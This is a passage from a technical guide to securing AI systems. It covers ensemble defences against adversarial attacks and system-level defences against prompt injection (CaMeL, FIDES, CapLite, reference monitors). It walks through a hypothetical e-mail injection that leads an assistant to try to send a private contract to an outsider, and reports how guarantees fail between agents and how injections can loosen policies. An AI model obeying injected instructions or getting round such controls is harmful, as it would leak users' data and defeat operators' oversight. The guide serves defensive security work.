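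Training data and methods can also carry over between models. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that safe answers from a different model family worked about as well for repairing an older model as answers from its own improved successor. But the same method can have different results on different models. After the same kind of multilingual safety training in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), harmful prompts in nine languages other than English succeeded 1.2 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 and 2.4 percent of the time on Apertus. Only the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

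An outside filter that reads only the user's input can stay in place when the model behind it changes. Angell and colleagues recommend such safeguards partly because developers can upgrade them separately. But the new model may comply with attacks that the filter misses and the old model refused. If the filter also reads the model's answers, a change in their style or format may affect it. *PandaGuard* found that added defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half, with larger reductions on the more vulnerable models, so a result from the old model can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

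Other parts need to be redone for every version, including the search for new attacks, calibration, certificates, any probe that uses the model's internal numbers, and the count of harmless inputs that the system wrongly blocks.

### The check for each new version

1. Ask the supplier what changed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, new safety training on the same pretrained model left the weaknesses almost unchanged, while a new pretraining run changed many of them. That training differed only in the order of its examples, so new safety data call for a fuller test. If the supplier won't answer, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts may help. With 50 random prompts, the pattern of failures identified a model's pretraining run among 75 candidates 98 percent of the time, though only for models with the same safety training.
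2. Replay the whole attack collection on the new version, with the settings, tools and compression that the site will use.
3. Search for new attacks on the new version with at least the budget spent on the old one, and try anything that works on the old version too.
4. Keep a record for each input, not just the totals. It should contain the correct answer, both versions' answers with and without an attack, their confidence, the attack that worked and the number of attempts it took. In a comparison of several models, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found that the choice of prompt accounted for more of the variation in results than the choice of model. Testing both versions on the same inputs keeps that variation from obscuring the effect of the update.
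5. Test the old version twice to see how many flips occur by chance. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 10 percent of the time. In 20 tries it has a 12 percent chance of never doing so, and about one such prompt in nine would look safe in a first test and broken in a second, although the model was the same.
6. Count the negative flips and the robustness negative flips, and sort them by kind. Four hundred lost pictures scattered over many subjects are a different problem from 400 that all show knife attacks. Have someone look at the most harmful ones, because a flip rate gives every picture the same weight.
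7. Set the acceptable number of losses before looking at the results, with a stricter limit for the most harmful kinds. If the new version exceeds a limit, keep the old one running while the supplier works on the problem, or send the affected kinds of picture to a moderator. Add the lost inputs and the attacks that exposed them to the collection for the next update.

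## Using several different models together

An operator who keeps the old photo filter running alongside the new one has a simple two-model defence. In the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, 5,600 withstood attack on both filters, 400 only on the old one and 900 only on the new one. Suppose all the pictures are violent and the site blocks any picture that either filter flags. An attacker then needs a single noise pattern that gets past both filters, so at least 6,900 pictures withstand the attacks tried, compared with 6,500 for the new filter alone. However, the site must run two filters on every upload, and it blocks every harmless picture that either one wrongly flags.

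Redundancy means having several components do the same job, so that the system still works when one of them fails. Identical copies protect against random breakdowns, but identical models give the same wrong answer to the same picture. This is a common-mode failure, in which several components fail on the same input for a shared reason. Redundancy therefore helps against an attacker only if the models make different mistakes.

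### Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy

The researchers who call the weaknesses of deep learning endogenous propose a design called Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy. It comes from an approach to network security known as mimic defence, which engineers already use in some web servers and domain name servers. On the photo site it would work as follows:

1. An input agent sends each upload to several filters.
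2. The filters do the same job, but their developers have used different training data, network designs or training methods. Each filter classifies the picture separately.
3. A ruling module compares the answers. On ordinary pictures the filters should mostly agree, so disagreement suggests an attack or an unusual picture.
4. The ruling module decides what the site does, for instance by majority vote or by averaging the filters' probabilities.
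5. A scheduler takes suspect filters out of service and replaces them with others from a pool.

In this design, disagreement between the models changes the outcome, whereas the deep ensembles described earlier use it only to measure uncertainty. The design does not need a list of known attacks, which makes it attractive against new ones.

Majority voting works only if most of the filters are right. If an attack fools two filters out of three, the vote gives the wrong answer, and a scheduler that treats the outvoted filter as suspect removes the only one that was right. Comparing answers is also harder when they are free text, because two language models can word the same answer differently. The proponents leave language models, and the comparison of unlike outputs, to later research.

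### The "safety space" argument

The proponents support the design with a geometric argument. For a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, they define a model's safety space as the set of perturbations that leave its answer correct:

*S_f* = {δ : *f*(*x* + δ) = *y*}.

They then combine three models by averaging their probabilities, and argue that an attack is unlikely to succeed unless it leads most of the models to the same wrong answer. They describe the combined safety space as the intersection of the three separate ones and say the overlap makes it larger.

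An intersection cannot be larger than any of its parts, because it contains only the perturbations that every model withstands. Suppose there are ten possible noise patterns. Filter A withstands patterns 1 to 7, filter B withstands 1 to 4 and 8 to 10, and filter C withstands 4 to 10. Only pattern 4 is in the intersection. But at least two filters withstand each of the ten patterns, so a majority vote is always right. The safety space of the vote is

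(*S_A* ∩ *S_B*) ∪ (*S_A* ∩ *S_C*) ∪ (*S_B* ∩ *S_C*),

which contains every pattern that at least two filters withstand.

The set of patterns that the vote withstands can also be smaller than each filter's own safety space. Suppose A withstands only patterns 1 to 4, B withstands 1 and 5 to 7, and C withstands 1 and 8 to 10. Each filter withstands four patterns, but the vote withstands only pattern 1. Voting therefore helps when the filters are mostly right under attack, but it can do harm when they are mostly wrong. If the site instead blocks whatever any filter flags, it withstands every pattern that at least one filter withstands, which is all ten in both examples.

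If a system averages its models' scores, a single fooled model can change the result by being very confident, and attacks often produce confident mistakes. For example, if two filters rate an attacked picture 60 percent likely to be violent and the third rates it 1 percent, the average is about 40 percent and the picture gets through, although two of the three filters were right.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, argue that an attack on a group of models has to lie where the models' weak regions overlap, so the defender should make that overlap small.

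### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three filters misses 10 percent of violent pictures, and whether one filter misses a picture has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that at least two miss it is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. With more than two labels the vote would go wrong on at most 2.8 percent of inputs, since two mistaken models might choose different wrong labels.

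Now suppose all three filters share half of their failures. They all miss the same 5 percent of pictures. On the remaining 95 percent, each fails at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or 5.26 percent, independently of the others. At least two then fail on 0.80 percent of those pictures, so the vote misses

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 0.058,

or about 5.8 percent. Adding more filters of the same kind barely helps, because no vote can correct a mistake that every member makes.

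| Number of filters | Pictures missed, independent failures | Pictures missed, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

An attacker with 20 violent pictures drawn at random has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one past a single filter. With three filters and a vote, the chance is 43 percent if the filters fail independently and about 70 percent if they share half their failures.

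These figures assume that the attacker does not adapt to the group. The linear filters used earlier show what happens when the attacker does. Take three of them whose weights have unrelated signs. Changes of 0.01 per pixel aimed at one filter lower its total by 2 but, as before, hardly affect the others. But an attacker who knows all three sets of weights can move each pixel in the direction that lowers at least two of the totals. For any one filter, this is the right direction at three quarters of the pixels, so its total falls by

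2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 1.

All three totals fall by 1, and doubling the noise to 0.02 per pixel lowers them by 2. Adding the second and third filters therefore doubles the noise the attacker needs, even though the three filters have nothing in common. With nine unrelated filters, the attacker needs about 3.7 times as much. The noise required grows roughly with the square root of the number of filters, while the computation grows in proportion to the number of filters.

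### The 2024 experiments, by what the attacker could see

Proponents of using several different models together published a set of experiments in 2024. In most of the experiments on adversarial examples, the attack targeted only one of the models.

In one experiment, researchers trained three or more networks of the same design on about 10,000 pictures in five classes, but transformed the pictures differently for each network, for example by keeping only the edges or only the local texture. An attack that cut its target's accuracy below 1 percent could leave other networks above 90 percent. The researchers also attacked one of three object detectors and passed the altered pictures to the whole group. A group trained to be diverse located objects better than an ordinary group in every comparison. When the researchers built the attacks on an outside model instead, both groups did worse, but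 the diverse group's performance fell less.

Another test used a printed patch designed to hide a person from a detector. The patch fooled two of the three detectors, including the one it was built on, and only the third still found the person. A majority vote would have missed the person, although the proponents present the result as a success for using several models.

In a harder experiment, they attacked all three members of the ensemble at once, using five standard attacks including AutoAttack. Their training method kept accuracy higher than two earlier methods for making ensembles robust. One of these, ADP, trains networks to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong labels. ADP is a weak baseline, because another team had already reduced its accuracy to zero with a stronger attack.

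The proponents also entered a group of object-detection models in a public contest they organised, and report that it resisted the attacks well. They gave contestants only one of the models, so the contest tested whether attacks on a known model transfer to hidden ones. Keeping the models secret gives some protection, but attackers can still develop their attacks on substitute models.

Further experiments dealt with backdoors and poisoned data. To remove backdoors from image models, the researchers planted their own triggers in several copies of a model, trained the copies to ignore those triggers, and combined the copies. They report that three known backdoor attacks then almost never succeeded. Two other experiments, on text models, each produced a single repaired model, so they provide little evidence about running several at once. None of the experiments tested replacing suspect models,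 and the proponents describe their work on diversity as only one step towards testing the whole design.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's results have a similar limit. Their training method adds a penalty when the slopes of two members' losses point the same way, measured by the cosine

cos(*g*₁, *g*₂) = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|),

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ list the slopes for each pixel. They built attacks on separately trained substitutes and tested them on groups of five networks with mixed designs. On CIFAR-10, under the most successful of five attacks, the penalty raised accuracy from 10.6 to 42.4 percent and lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 89.7 to 88.2 percent. When the attacker could make changes three times as large, accuracy under the most successful attack was only 7.1 percent, compared with 3.1 percent without the penalty.

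The researchers did not test an attacker with access to the real ensemble members. A cosine of zero corresponds to the unrelated linear filters, and an attacker could still defeat those filters together by using twice the noise.

### When attackers target the whole group

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of how they worked.

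Feature squeezing comes closest to the comparison step in Dynamic Heterogeneous Redundancy. It classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. Another defence combines a general classifier of handwritten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits, and treats low agreement among them as a warning. A third, which He and colleagues assembled from three published detectors, rejects a picture if any detector flags it.

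They succeeded on every picture they tried, with small changes. The table gives the average size of the change as a Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Combined defence | Pictures | Change needed without a defence | Change needed against the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| General classifier and 20 specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
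| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The combinations made attacks only slightly harder. A change of 0.18, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each colour value by less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most of the gain from feature squeezing on digits came from the colour reduction, which alone required a change of 3.86. The attack on the general classifier and its specialists made every member that could recognise the target digit choose it, so there was no disagreement for the system to detect.

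He and colleagues also measured how often an attack built against one of the three detectors fooled another. The rate ranged from 18 to 96 percent, depending on which detector the attack was built against and which it was tested on. The detectors shared many weaknesses even though researchers had designed them independently.

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 also combined several models. In one, each network learned to answer a different yes-or-no question about the picture's class, such as whether it was in a particular half of the classes. Together the answers worked like an error-correcting code, so a few wrong ones should not have changed the predicted class. The designers had reported 57 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues found that the defence took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable, so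 the designers' attacks had failed for a reason unrelated to robustness. After removing those steps and repeating the attack from several starting points, they reduced the accuracy to under 5 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP, the diversity method used as a comparison in 2024, without any special trick. Its designers had reported 48.4 percent accuracy at a small perturbation limit, using attacks with only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26 percent, running 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent, and repeating each attack three times reduced it to 7 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, and accuracy fell to zero.

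The remaining defence took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran an ordinary search on the average. Although this search wasn't designed for a majority vote, it reduced the group's accuracy to 1.5 percent.

These results don't prove that every combination of models will fail. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of such techniques may improve robustness, but that a strong adaptive test is needed to show it. An operator should therefore ask a supplier for the results of an adaptive attack on the whole group, not just on one member.

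### Language models make the same mistakes

Even when nobody attacks them, language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

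Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the agreement, because accurate models that gave the same right answer would be marked wrong. Even so, it is risky to assume that two good models from different companies fail independently.

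Shared mistakes also weaken a common arrangement in which one language model checks the answers of another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company.

When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for a majority vote of all 15. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

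Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above their average accuracy of 74.6 percent. It lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that answered fewer than 60 percent correctly. An operator who doesn't know which model is best for a task might gain from a vote, but one who has tested the models can do better by using the best one.

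They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and take this as a sign that the group knew the answers but could not agree on them. Fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time, so this figure is little evidence of what the models know.

### Choosing models that differ

If shared errors limit what a vote can do, the operator can look for models that share fewer of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to do this without any labelled questions. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and measured how well the models' answers compress together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of the text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

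[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 800 bytes, the distance is 0.8. If it compresses to 600, the answers share more structure and the distance is 0.4. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement with the characters shuffled, then removed the part of the distance that length and character frequency could explain.

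Pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant. Those differences in meaning predicted shared errors much less well.

Tieman and Markou then chose groups of five models that differed most from one another and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 correct answers instead of 71.6. Choosing for diversity therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten. This is worthwhile because it takes little extra effort once the models are available, but the gain is much smaller than it would be if the models failed independently. Tieman and Markou suggest that there was little diversity to exploit, even though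 the 38 models came from 20 providers. They tested ordinary questions, so the gain may be smaller against an attacker who searches for shared weaknesses.

### Layering different kinds of defence

An operator can also combine defences that work in different ways around a single model. The security company Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) used the game to compare defences on about 280,000 prompts from more than 15,000 players. The players were randomly assigned to one of three OpenAI models and one of three uses.

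One defence was a plain text check for forbidden strings such as the word "password". Another was a second call to the same language model to check whether the player was acting suspiciously. A third was a long instruction in the prompt. The hardest level combined all three and blocked a message if any of them flagged it. Everyone who reached this level had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 percent of them beat the combination, depending on the use.

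Pfister and colleagues also took the last prompt from each session and ran it against each defence. Only 14.5 percent of these attacks were blocked by all three, so the defences were catching different ones. This differs from the result for the three image detectors, where one search defeated them all. The Gandalf defences have less in common, since one is ordinary code, and the players had to work by trial and error, without access to the model's weights. Some players may also have given up where a paid attacker would have continued. The result is encouraging for a service that faces many casual attackers, but it doesn't show that the layers would withstand an automated search run by an attacker who knows all of them.

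Layered defences make a system less useful to honest users. If any one defence can block a message, their false alarms add up. Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 legitimate requests that resembled attacks, and most of the defences performed quite differently on these than on ordinary requests. The long instruction also made the model's answers shorter and changed their content even when the system blocked nothing, which a count of refused requests would have missed. Pfister and colleagues had spent more effort on the instruction than on the model that judged the players, so their results don't settle which kind of defence is best.

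Attackers usually fail several times before they succeed, so a system can stop more attacks by limiting failed attempts. Pfister and colleagues calculated that ending a session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75 percent of the attacks that got past all the individual checks. It would also have locked out some honest users with unusual requests, so the limit has to suit the service's users.

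### Choosing the members

For the photo site, each filter should first pass the adaptive tests on its own, because a vote among filters that an attacker can usually fool may be worse than a single one of them. The operator should then choose filters that differ in training data, pretraining run and network design. Two products built on the same pretrained model should count as little more than one filter, because in the experiment with 150 small language models, those from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same jailbreaks.

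Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to how similarly they behave. In the Colombian benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. A component that doesn't learn from data, such as Gandalf's text check, may add more diversity than another large model, even if it catches few attacks on its own.

### Measuring common-mode failure

The operator can measure shared failures on a labelled set of inputs by recording which members fail on each one. Tieman and Markou's measure for a pair of models is the product of two shares:

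shared failure = P(both wrong, given that at least one is) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

The second share is always 1 for a filter with two labels. Suppose two filters each miss 1,000 of 10,000 violent pictures, and 400 of these are the same pictures. At least one filter misses 1,600, so the shared failure is 400/1,600, or 25 percent. If the filters failed independently, they would both miss about 100 pictures and at least one would miss 1,900, so the shared failure would be only 5.3 percent. Because 25 percent is far higher, the second filter protects much less than its own accuracy suggests.

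The operator needs this count for three kinds of input. The first is ordinary pictures, which reveal mistakes the models share even without an attacker. The second is attacks built on one member and replayed on the others, which show how well the group resists someone who knows only that member. The third is pictures altered by a single change that fools the whole group, which testers should search for using all the models' weights and the actual voting rule. The third count usually matters most, because it includes shared weaknesses that the other two miss. The operator has to repeat all three counts after replacing any member.

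### Setting the voting rule

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The next table is for the same three filters as before, which each miss 10 percent of violent pictures, with the added assumption that each wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. "Shared" means that all three filters make half of their mistakes of each kind on the same pictures.

| The site blocks a picture if | Violent pictures missed, independent | Violent pictures missed, shared | Harmless pictures blocked, independent | Harmless pictures blocked, shared |
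|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter flags it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

If the models fail independently, blocking a picture when any model flags it, instead of when a majority do, removes nearly all the misses. If half of the failures are shared, the same change reduces misses only from 5.8 to 5.0 percent and quadruples the number of harmless pictures blocked. An operator who assumes independence could therefore choose a strict rule that annoys users and stops few additional attacks.

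Pfister and colleagues put the choice into a formula. They score a defence as

(1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness,

where security is the share of attackers who fail, usefulness is the share of honest sessions that the system never blocks, and λ, between 0 and 1, says how much the operator cares about honest users. With only a few defences, a program can try every possible rule and pick the one with the highest score. In their data, the best rule for some values of λ lay between blocking on any objection and blocking only when all the defences objected. The shares should come from the site's own users and from attackers who know the rule.

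The site can also let moderators decide when the filters disagree. It then misses a violent picture only if all three filters miss it or a moderator makes a mistake. For every 100,000 harmless uploads, the moderators would check about 3,000 pictures if the filters' mistakes are independent and about 1,500 if half of the mistakes are shared. For language models, a stricter rule can similarly turn wrong answers into unanswered questions. When Tieman and Markou required four of five models to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions than the comparison groups but were no more accurate on the questions they answered.

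An attacker who can fool only one filter can still fill the moderators' queue by uploading thousands of pictures on which the filters disagree. The operator should therefore limit how many disputed pictures one account can submit, and decide in advance what happens to a disputed picture when no moderator is free to check it.

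## Limiting what a fooled model can do

Repairs, tests and additional models can reduce the number of attacks that succeed, but some still will, so the operator also has to limit the harm a fooled model can do. A fooled photo filter lets one bad picture onto the site, and a moderator can remove it later. But a fooled assistant with access to e-mail and files can do anything its tools allow, including sending out a private file that nobody can recall.

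### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other institutions, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security outside it. Operating systems already handle programs this way. Each time a program tries to open a protected file, the operating system checks whether it has permission and refuses if it doesn't, without trying to work out whether the program is malicious.

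Security then depends on a limited set of parts, the trusted computing base. It includes the operating system, the isolation between programs, the policy, and the reference monitor, which checks every requested action against that policy. The model is outside this base, and so are most tools and everything they return. The designer assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so the protection has to work whether an outsider has hijacked the model, the model has misunderstood its task, or training has given it harmful goals.

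Tightening a policy also has a more predictable effect than retraining a model. If an engineer removes one action from the permitted set, every action that was already forbidden stays forbidden, as long as the enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning. Retraining the photo filter, by contrast, could make previously safe pictures vulnerable. However, a predictable policy can still permit something it shouldn't.

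### An e-mail with hidden instructions

Suppose the photo site's operator asks an assistant to summarise the newest e-mails about a filter upgrade and send the summary to the manager. One e-mail, from an outsider, contains hidden instructions to send the site's private supplier contract to the outsider's address. Assume the model's training and filters have failed and it tries to obey.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. This task needs permission to read e-mail and send one message, so the assistant starts without access to files, and its attempt to open the contract fails. This protection disappears if the operator asks for something that involves the contract, such as checking a price in it.

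In that case, the reference monitor can still stop the contract from leaving the system. Before an e-mail is sent, the monitor checks the recipient against a rule, such as one that allows only recipients the operator has named. The outsider isn't among them, so the monitor blocks the message, regardless of why the model tried to send it. But the monitor has to cover every route out of the system, a principle called complete mediation. A rule for e-mail is of little use if the assistant can put the contract's text into a web address and open it.

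Another approach is to separate instructions from data, so that the request never arises. One model uses only the operator's words to plan the task, which is to read the e-mails, summarise them and send the summary to the manager. Another model, which has no tools, writes the summary. Because the planning model never reads the e-mails, nothing in them can add a step to the plan.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data move. One label lists who may read an item, and another says whether an outsider could have written it. Suppose the operator and the manager may read the contract, and the operator and the outsider may read the outsider's e-mail. Text that draws on both may go only to people on both lists:

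{operator, manager} ∩ {operator, outsider} = {operator}.

The combined text also counts as untrusted because part of it came from an outsider. A translation or paraphrase of the contract inherits its label, so the system refuses to send the contract to the outsider in any of these forms. It refuses even when the operator has asked the assistant to reply to the outsider, which the simple rule about recipients would allow.

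| Mechanism | What it checks | Why the contract stays private | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Which permissions the task needs | The assistant cannot open files | Misuse of the files and tools the task does need |
| Reference monitor | Each requested action and its details | The operator did not name the outsider as a recipient | Harmful actions that the policy permits |
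| Separate planning | Which model reads which text | The plan has no step that sends the contract | False content in the planned steps |
| Information-flow control | Where data came from and who may read them | The outsider may not read the contract | False content sent to people who may read it |

None of these mechanisms stops a false summary. The hidden instructions can make the summarising model report that the supplier has cancelled the upgrade, or leave out a warning. The message still goes to the right person through the right tool, as the operator asked. A stricter policy could allow only trusted text in messages, but then the assistant could never pass on a summary of outside mail.

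### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines separate planning with information-flow control. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole task as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores whatever the tools return in variables that the planning model never reads.
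3. When the program needs to process stored text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether the policy allows the call.

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add an action that the program doesn't contain. The quarantined model's output can still be false.

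In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with published weights, most of them small. A standard injection succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 attempts without a defence and in 20 with CaMeL, 17 of them on the same model. Resisting a fixed attack would be weak evidence that a filter works, but CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly generated attacks succeeded 2.5 percent of the time with CaMeL and 17.5 percent of the time without a defence.

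The protection makes agents much less useful, at least with weaker models. In Xu and colleagues' tests without attacks, models completed 59.4 percent of tasks undefended and 24.9 percent with CaMeL. Some models often failed to write a program that would run, one of them in 68 percent of its attempts.

CaMeL also needs more computation, though estimates vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task with GPT-4o. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that the time per task rose from 11.5 to 165.5 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 14.2 to 105.4 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), CaMeL completed 30.0 percent of ordinary tasks and used 4.86 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A combination of two lighter defences completed 77.5 percent with fewer tokens than the undefended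 agent, and 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded. The combination lacks CaMeL's guarantee, but it may suit an assistant that can do little harm.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems in which a main agent gives work to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. On a set of professional tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

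They also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. In one test, an agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that contained hidden instructions. The main agent included a summary of the result in its request to a messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the summary as part of its user's instructions and e-mailed the details to an outsider, although all three agents were running CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. The fix lowered the average attack success rate on a separate benchmark from 0.2 percent to zero, but it reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

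### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. FIDES keeps untrusted data in variables, hidden from the planning model. The model may open a variable, but all its later decisions count as untrusted. It can also query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted, such as to yes or no on whether an e-mail requests a meeting. A yes or no is too short to carry hidden instructions.

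With a typical policy, FIDES allows the assistant to send data if either of two conditions holds:

- The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from trusted information.
- Every recipient may read the data.

In the contract example, the planning model can leave the e-mails hidden and have the quarantined model summarise them. Sending the summary then meets the first condition, because the operator asked for it. If the planning model opens the outsider's e-mail instead, sending the contract to the outsider meets neither condition. But sending the summary to the manager fails too, because the decision is no longer trusted and the manager isn't on the list of people who may read that e-mail. The system has to either refuse this legitimate request or ask the operator to approve it.

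FIDES limits direct flows of data, but the assistant's choice of actions can still leak information. Suppose the assistant accepts a supplier's invitation only if the contract price is above a certain amount. The supplier then learns whether the price is above that amount without receiving any of the contract's text. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because preventing all such leaks would require forbidding too many actions.

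They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks described earlier. Excluding misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 of them through with its policy checks off and none with them on. When there was no attack, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent of tasks, averaged over the four kinds of task. FIDES completed 61 percent without policy checks and 50 percent with them. About two thirds of the loss came from the model's difficulty in working with hidden variables, and the rest from the checks. FIDES still did better under the checks than the ordinary agent, which completed 42 percent with them. This 8-point advantage grew to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

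### Who writes the policy

Somebody has to write the policy that both systems depend on. A phone app does much the same job every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. This is harder for an assistant, which gets a different task with each request. A rule such as "do not share sensitive data" also needs a definition of "sensitive" that ordinary code can apply.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs and finds problems with both human-written and model-written policies. People make mistakes when they write detailed rules. A model can write rules for each request, but an attacker may be able to influence the model. Progent, one of the systems examined, can update its policy after a model has read the tools' results, so an injection in those results might loosen the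 rules meant to stop it.

Xu and colleagues tested this on mostly small models. When each agent's own model wrote its Progent policy, attacks succeeded 676 times across 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too strict elsewhere, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4 to 43.8 percent.

Their own system, CapLite, uses fixed rules to derive its policy from the tools' descriptions. Before the model reads any e-mail or other outside material, it must commit to the changes it will make and the messages it will send. The system carries out an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other important details exactly. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks. In the contract example, it would have to ask for confirmation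 because the request says "the manager" instead of giving an address. It also doesn't check the text of messages, so it would let the false summary through.

### Asking a person to approve

When a policy can't settle whether an action is safe, the system can ask a person. If it asks too often, people start approving requests without reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted how many approvals different agents needed.

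With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every action with real consequences needed about 48 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed. FIDES needed about 19, because it asked only when an action failed the policy checks. Without any approvals, the first agent completed 24.3 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES that gives the planning model the policy, completed 59.1 percent.

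Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the e-mail is trustworthy and let the assistant do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the e-mail, they have approved that too.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions and approve legitimate ones, so their counts don't measure how well real users would decide. To help users decide, the approval screen should show the action, the recipient, the data and their origin. Trusted code should fill in these details, because a hijacked model could write a misleading explanation.

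### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines eleven published attacks on agents and other products built on language models, and lists the security principles each one violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Control where information flows | All eleven |
| Grant only the permissions needed | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
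| Check every action | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
| Protect the trusted parts from tampering | ChatGPT's memory, Amp |
| Allow for human error | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

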